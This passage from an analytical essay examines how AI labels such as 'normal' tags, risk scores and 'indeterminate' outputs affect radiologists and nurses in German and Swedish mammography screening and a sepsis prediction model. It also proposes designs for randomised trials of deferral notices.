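| Rated normal, AI group | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.13 |
| Rated normal, control group | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.23 |
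| Not rated normal, AI group | 23.0% | 9.2% | 15.7 |
| Not rated normal, control group | 17.6% | 7.0% | 12.5 |

About 96% of the AI group's examinations in the "not rated normal" row were unclassified, so the row's recall rate is a fair guide to how often unclassified examinations led to recall. The row's cancer rate is not a fair guide to their cancer rate, because the few highly suspicious examinations in the row probably contained a large share of the cancers.

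Radiologists recalled 9.2% of these women in the AI group and 7.0% in the control group, but this does not show that the missing tag made them more vigilant. The AI's alerts account for some of the difference, and the radiologists did not choose their software at random. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function. If the second reader did not use the AI viewer either, those examinations counted as controls, even though the first reader already knew that the AI had not rated them normal. The researchers' adjustment corrects for the uneven mix of examinations in the two groups, but not for what those readers knew.

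Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the "normal" tag may discourage needless recalls. The unadjusted figures don't show this, because among women whose scans the AI rated normal, radiologists recalled slightly more in the AI group than in the control group. They also found fewer cancers among these women in the AI group, 20 compared with about 36 expected at the control group's rate. The tag may have reassured radiologists too much, or the women in the two groups may have differed. Cancers that every radiologist missed will appear only in later follow-up.

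The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. This assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations as they did in the study. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports on a 2026 study in which radiologists actually read only about a third of examinations. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. The different readers and set-up may explain the contrast. Radiologists may also recall more women when they know that the software has already removed the low-risk examinations.

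### Longer reading times for unclassified examinations

Radiologists in the German AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those rated highly suspicious. The missing tag might have made them read unclassified mammograms more carefully, but these are also harder to read and more often contain something to report, so they would probably take longer even without tagging. Control-group reading times might have shown whether the missing tag had an effect, but Eisemann and colleagues could not measure them.

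Two other studies compared reading times with and without AI on similar cases. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists for four months while their hospital switched the automatic display of AI results on or off by month. They read normal chest X-rays faster when the display was on, but it made little difference to their reading times for abnormal ones. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, radiologists read three-dimensional breast scans in an average of 36 seconds with AI and 41 without. The time saved was greatest, about 30%, for the scans with the lowest AI scores.

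If the German "normal" tag also saved 30% of reading time, the tagged examinations would have taken about 23 seconds without it. The tag would then explain half of the 14-second gap between tagged and unclassified examinations, and differences in difficulty would explain the other half. This is only an illustration, since the software and images differed. But it suggests that much of the gap comes from radiologists speeding up when the AI tags an examination as normal, as the fact-checkers did when the AI was confident, rather than from taking extra care when it leaves one unclassified.

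### The risk score in the Swedish trial

In the Swedish trial, MASAI, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. This avoided the German problem of radiologists choosing when to use AI. The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

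Readers saw the score in their worklist and again beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but readers were supposed to reveal the marks only at the end of their reading. About 1% of examinations carried an extra-high-risk flag, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and needed 44% fewer readings. Recall rates were 2.1% with AI and 1.9% without, a difference that chance could explain. The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a negative screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.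 Chance could explain that difference too, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started to introduce the method.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues showed radiologists the score on purpose. In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, they explain that they wanted radiologists to know how common cancer was among the examinations they were reading. They expected this to reduce false positives at low scores and false negatives at high ones. A doctor in the invented clinic should use the base rate in the same way.

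Among the first 40,000 women screened with AI, radiologists found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 at scores of 1 to 7, 4.7 at scores of 8 or 9, and 72.3 at a score of 10. The average was 6.1, so a score of 8 or 9 should hardly have changed a reader's estimate of the cancer risk, which makes it close to what Milgrom calls a neutral signal. The same may be true of the unclassified examinations in Germany. In Sweden, the 1.2% of examinations with the extra-high-risk flag contained 56% of the cancers found. If the highly suspicious examinations in Germany contained a similar share, the unclassified ones had about seven cancers per 1,000, close to the average of 6.4. A deferral message on these examinations would give readers a reason not to rely on the AI, but little reason to suspect cancer.

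Over the whole trial, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag, despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the AI more as they learned the results for the women they had recalled. This could help explain why the advantage in detection was 20% in the first report and 29% in the full trial. Short laboratory studies cannot show this kind of learning.

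But the trial randomised women to a whole programme that differed from ordinary screening in the score, the marks, the flag and the number of readers, so it cannot show what the score alone contributed. Within the AI group, a woman's score depended on her images, so comparing women with low scores to women with high scores also compares easy cases with hard ones.

Some Swedish examinations had no score, nearly always because the software had failed. These went to two radiologists, as in ordinary screening. The published totals imply five recalls and no cancers among the first 306 such examinations. These numbers are too small to show whether the missing score affected anyone.

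### A sepsis model that can answer "indeterminate"

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego that estimates every hour whether a patient is about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model compares the patient's data with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the patient is more unusual for each set than at least 95% of the examples in it, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no score. The label means that the data are unlike the stored examples, perhaps because of an error or missing tests, not that the patient is a borderline case.

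About 8% of hourly assessments were indeterminate for patients with sepsis and 20% for those without. An indeterminate result is therefore mild evidence against sepsis, whereas a deferral in the invented clinic was mild evidence of illness. If 3% of assessments involve sepsis, an indeterminate result lowers the chance of sepsis to about 1.2%. The designers had chosen the stored examples so that the model would seldom return this result for patients with sepsis. Someone who moved between the two systems would have to interpret a withheld answer in opposite ways.

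Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by cause, so that too much missing data, for example, could lead to a recommendation to order more tests. They also cite earlier research in which a message identifying unusual cases helped people correct a model's mistakes.

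After the model went into use in December 2022, nurses received an alert when they opened the chart of a patient whose score was above a threshold. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe no notice for indeterminate cases. A nurse who saw no alert could be looking at a patient with a low score or one the model could not assess. Classifying cases as indeterminate thus served mainly to prevent false alarms. The software also sent no alerts for 8 to 12 hours after a nurse had responded to one, or once staff had begun the standard sepsis treatment.

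The researchers found that nurses most often responded to the alerts by choosing "Will notify MD immediately", and closed only about 5.9% of alerts without responding. Over five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from earlier trends. Because the study compared periods before and after the alert began, it cannot rule out other causes for the difference. One of the two hospitals had no significant fall in deaths. The study also does not show how nurses would have responded to a notice that the model could not assess a patient.

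*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of COMPOSER in which a language model assesses 19 possible conditions when the score falls in an uncertain range. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* proposes flagging uncertain predictions of death from sepsis for a clinician to review, but tests the idea only on past records.

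### Randomising the label alone

Researchers can run large randomised trials of AI in routine care. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, found that moving suspicious X-rays up the queue did not speed up lung cancer diagnosis. Their trial included more than 93,000 X-rays from five English hospitals, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. Woznitza and colleagues recommend that future research separate the direct effect of the AI from the effects of changing the pathway.

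Hospitals can also randomise what a notice says. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes quick trials of this kind in a hospital's electronic records. In one example in *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials*, rewording and moving a flu vaccination alert barely changed how often it appeared. Removing its dismissal button and suppressing it in some areas cut alerts from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, without reducing vaccination orders. The wording of a deferral message might likewise matter less than the rules for showing and dismissing it.

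A trial in a programme like the German one could compare two kinds of reading session with the same software, cut-offs, "normal" tags and alerts. Examinations that the AI had not rated normal would carry a notice in one kind but not in the other. A third kind of session would hide all AI output, to test whether people read deferred cases as they would without AI. The software would still classify every examination in the background, so researchers could compare the same kinds of cases across all three.

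The trial should assign whole sessions at random, because if only some of these examinations in a session carried the notice, readers might assume the others were easy. Swedish radiologists already rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. Readers might still remember the notice from earlier sessions. Giving each radiologist one version for several months would reduce this problem but require more radiologists. Everyone would also have to use the same viewer for every examination.

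If the notice said "the AI is unsure" and appeared only on unclassified examinations, readers would realise that any examination with neither a notice nor a tag was highly suspicious. They would know this before giving their own opinion, which the delayed alert is meant to prevent. "The AI did not rate this examination as normal" would be true of both unclassified and highly suspicious examinations, so showing it on both would not reveal which were which. Using this wording would test whether stating what the missing tag already implies makes a difference, but not whether the word "unsure" does.

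At the German rates, detecting a 10% relative change in recalls would take about 16,000 examinations without a "normal" tag for each version of the screen. The 12 German sites produced about 10,000 of these a month, so comparing two versions would take a little over three months. Detecting a 10% change in cancers found would take about 100,000 for each version, or roughly 20 months. Both sample sizes would be somewhat larger if the trial randomised sessions instead of individual examinations. Detecting a change in reading times would take far fewer examinations, so researchers could learn fairly quickly whether the notice makes radiologists look longer, long before they could tell whether it helps them find more cancers.
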